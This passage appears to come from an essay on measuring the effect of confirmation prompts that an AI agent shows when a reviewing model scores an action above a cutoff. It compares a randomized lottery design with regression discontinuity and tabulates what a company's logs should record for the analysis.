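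Owen and Varian reject a version of this design in which the lottery covers the entire lower half of the scores. That version measures how the effect changes with the score slightly less precisely than a regression discontinuity does, with a variance of 13.09 instead of 12 in their units. It also treats more of the people who benefit least. But their formulas imply that it estimates the effect in the middle of the lower half almost four times as precisely as the regression discontinuity does. If the company cares more about avoiding harm than avoiding a few unnecessary prompts, adding prompts at random is the better first experiment.

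### What the log must record

Useful details are easily lost. The Kentucky court records, for example, contained risk levels but not points, so Albright had to reconstruct the points from each person's criminal history and other information. The records also omitted what officers and judges had discussed.

A company should start keeping the records below several weeks before it changes a cutoff, because a difference in discontinuities compares the jump at the cutoff before and after the change. It should keep them for actions on both sides of the cutoff, whether or not the agent prompted. In a lottery, it should record the chance of a prompt as well as the result, in case that chance later changes, for example from 50 to 20 percent.

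| What to record | Why the analyst needs it |
|---|---|
| The exact score or amount that the program used, and when | A level such as "high" does not show which cases were close to the cutoff |
| The cutoff, the version of the reviewing model, and the user's own limits and standing rules at that moment | These determine which actions should have triggered a prompt |
| Every attempt, including declined and abandoned ones | A log of completed actions leaves out those that the prompt stopped |
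| Failed reviews, marked separately from real scores | A timeout recorded as 100 looks like a very dangerous action |
| The odds of a prompt, the result of the lottery, and whether the prompt appeared | Software faults and standing rules can override the lottery |
| Other rules and displays that the score triggered | A badge or a slower model could cause part of the jump |
| Identifiers that link each action to a user, a session and earlier attempts at the same task | The analyst can find the first proposal and allow for repeated cases |
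| The user's answer to the prompt | The analyst can separate stopped actions from changes in later care |
| Later inspections, the size of the next task, changes to standing rules, and returns or undone work | These are the outcomes, and the analyst needs them on both sides of the cutoff |
| When the session ended | A user who had no later actions could not have inspected any |
| The transcript that the reviewer read, if the user permits it | The company can score the action again to measure noise |
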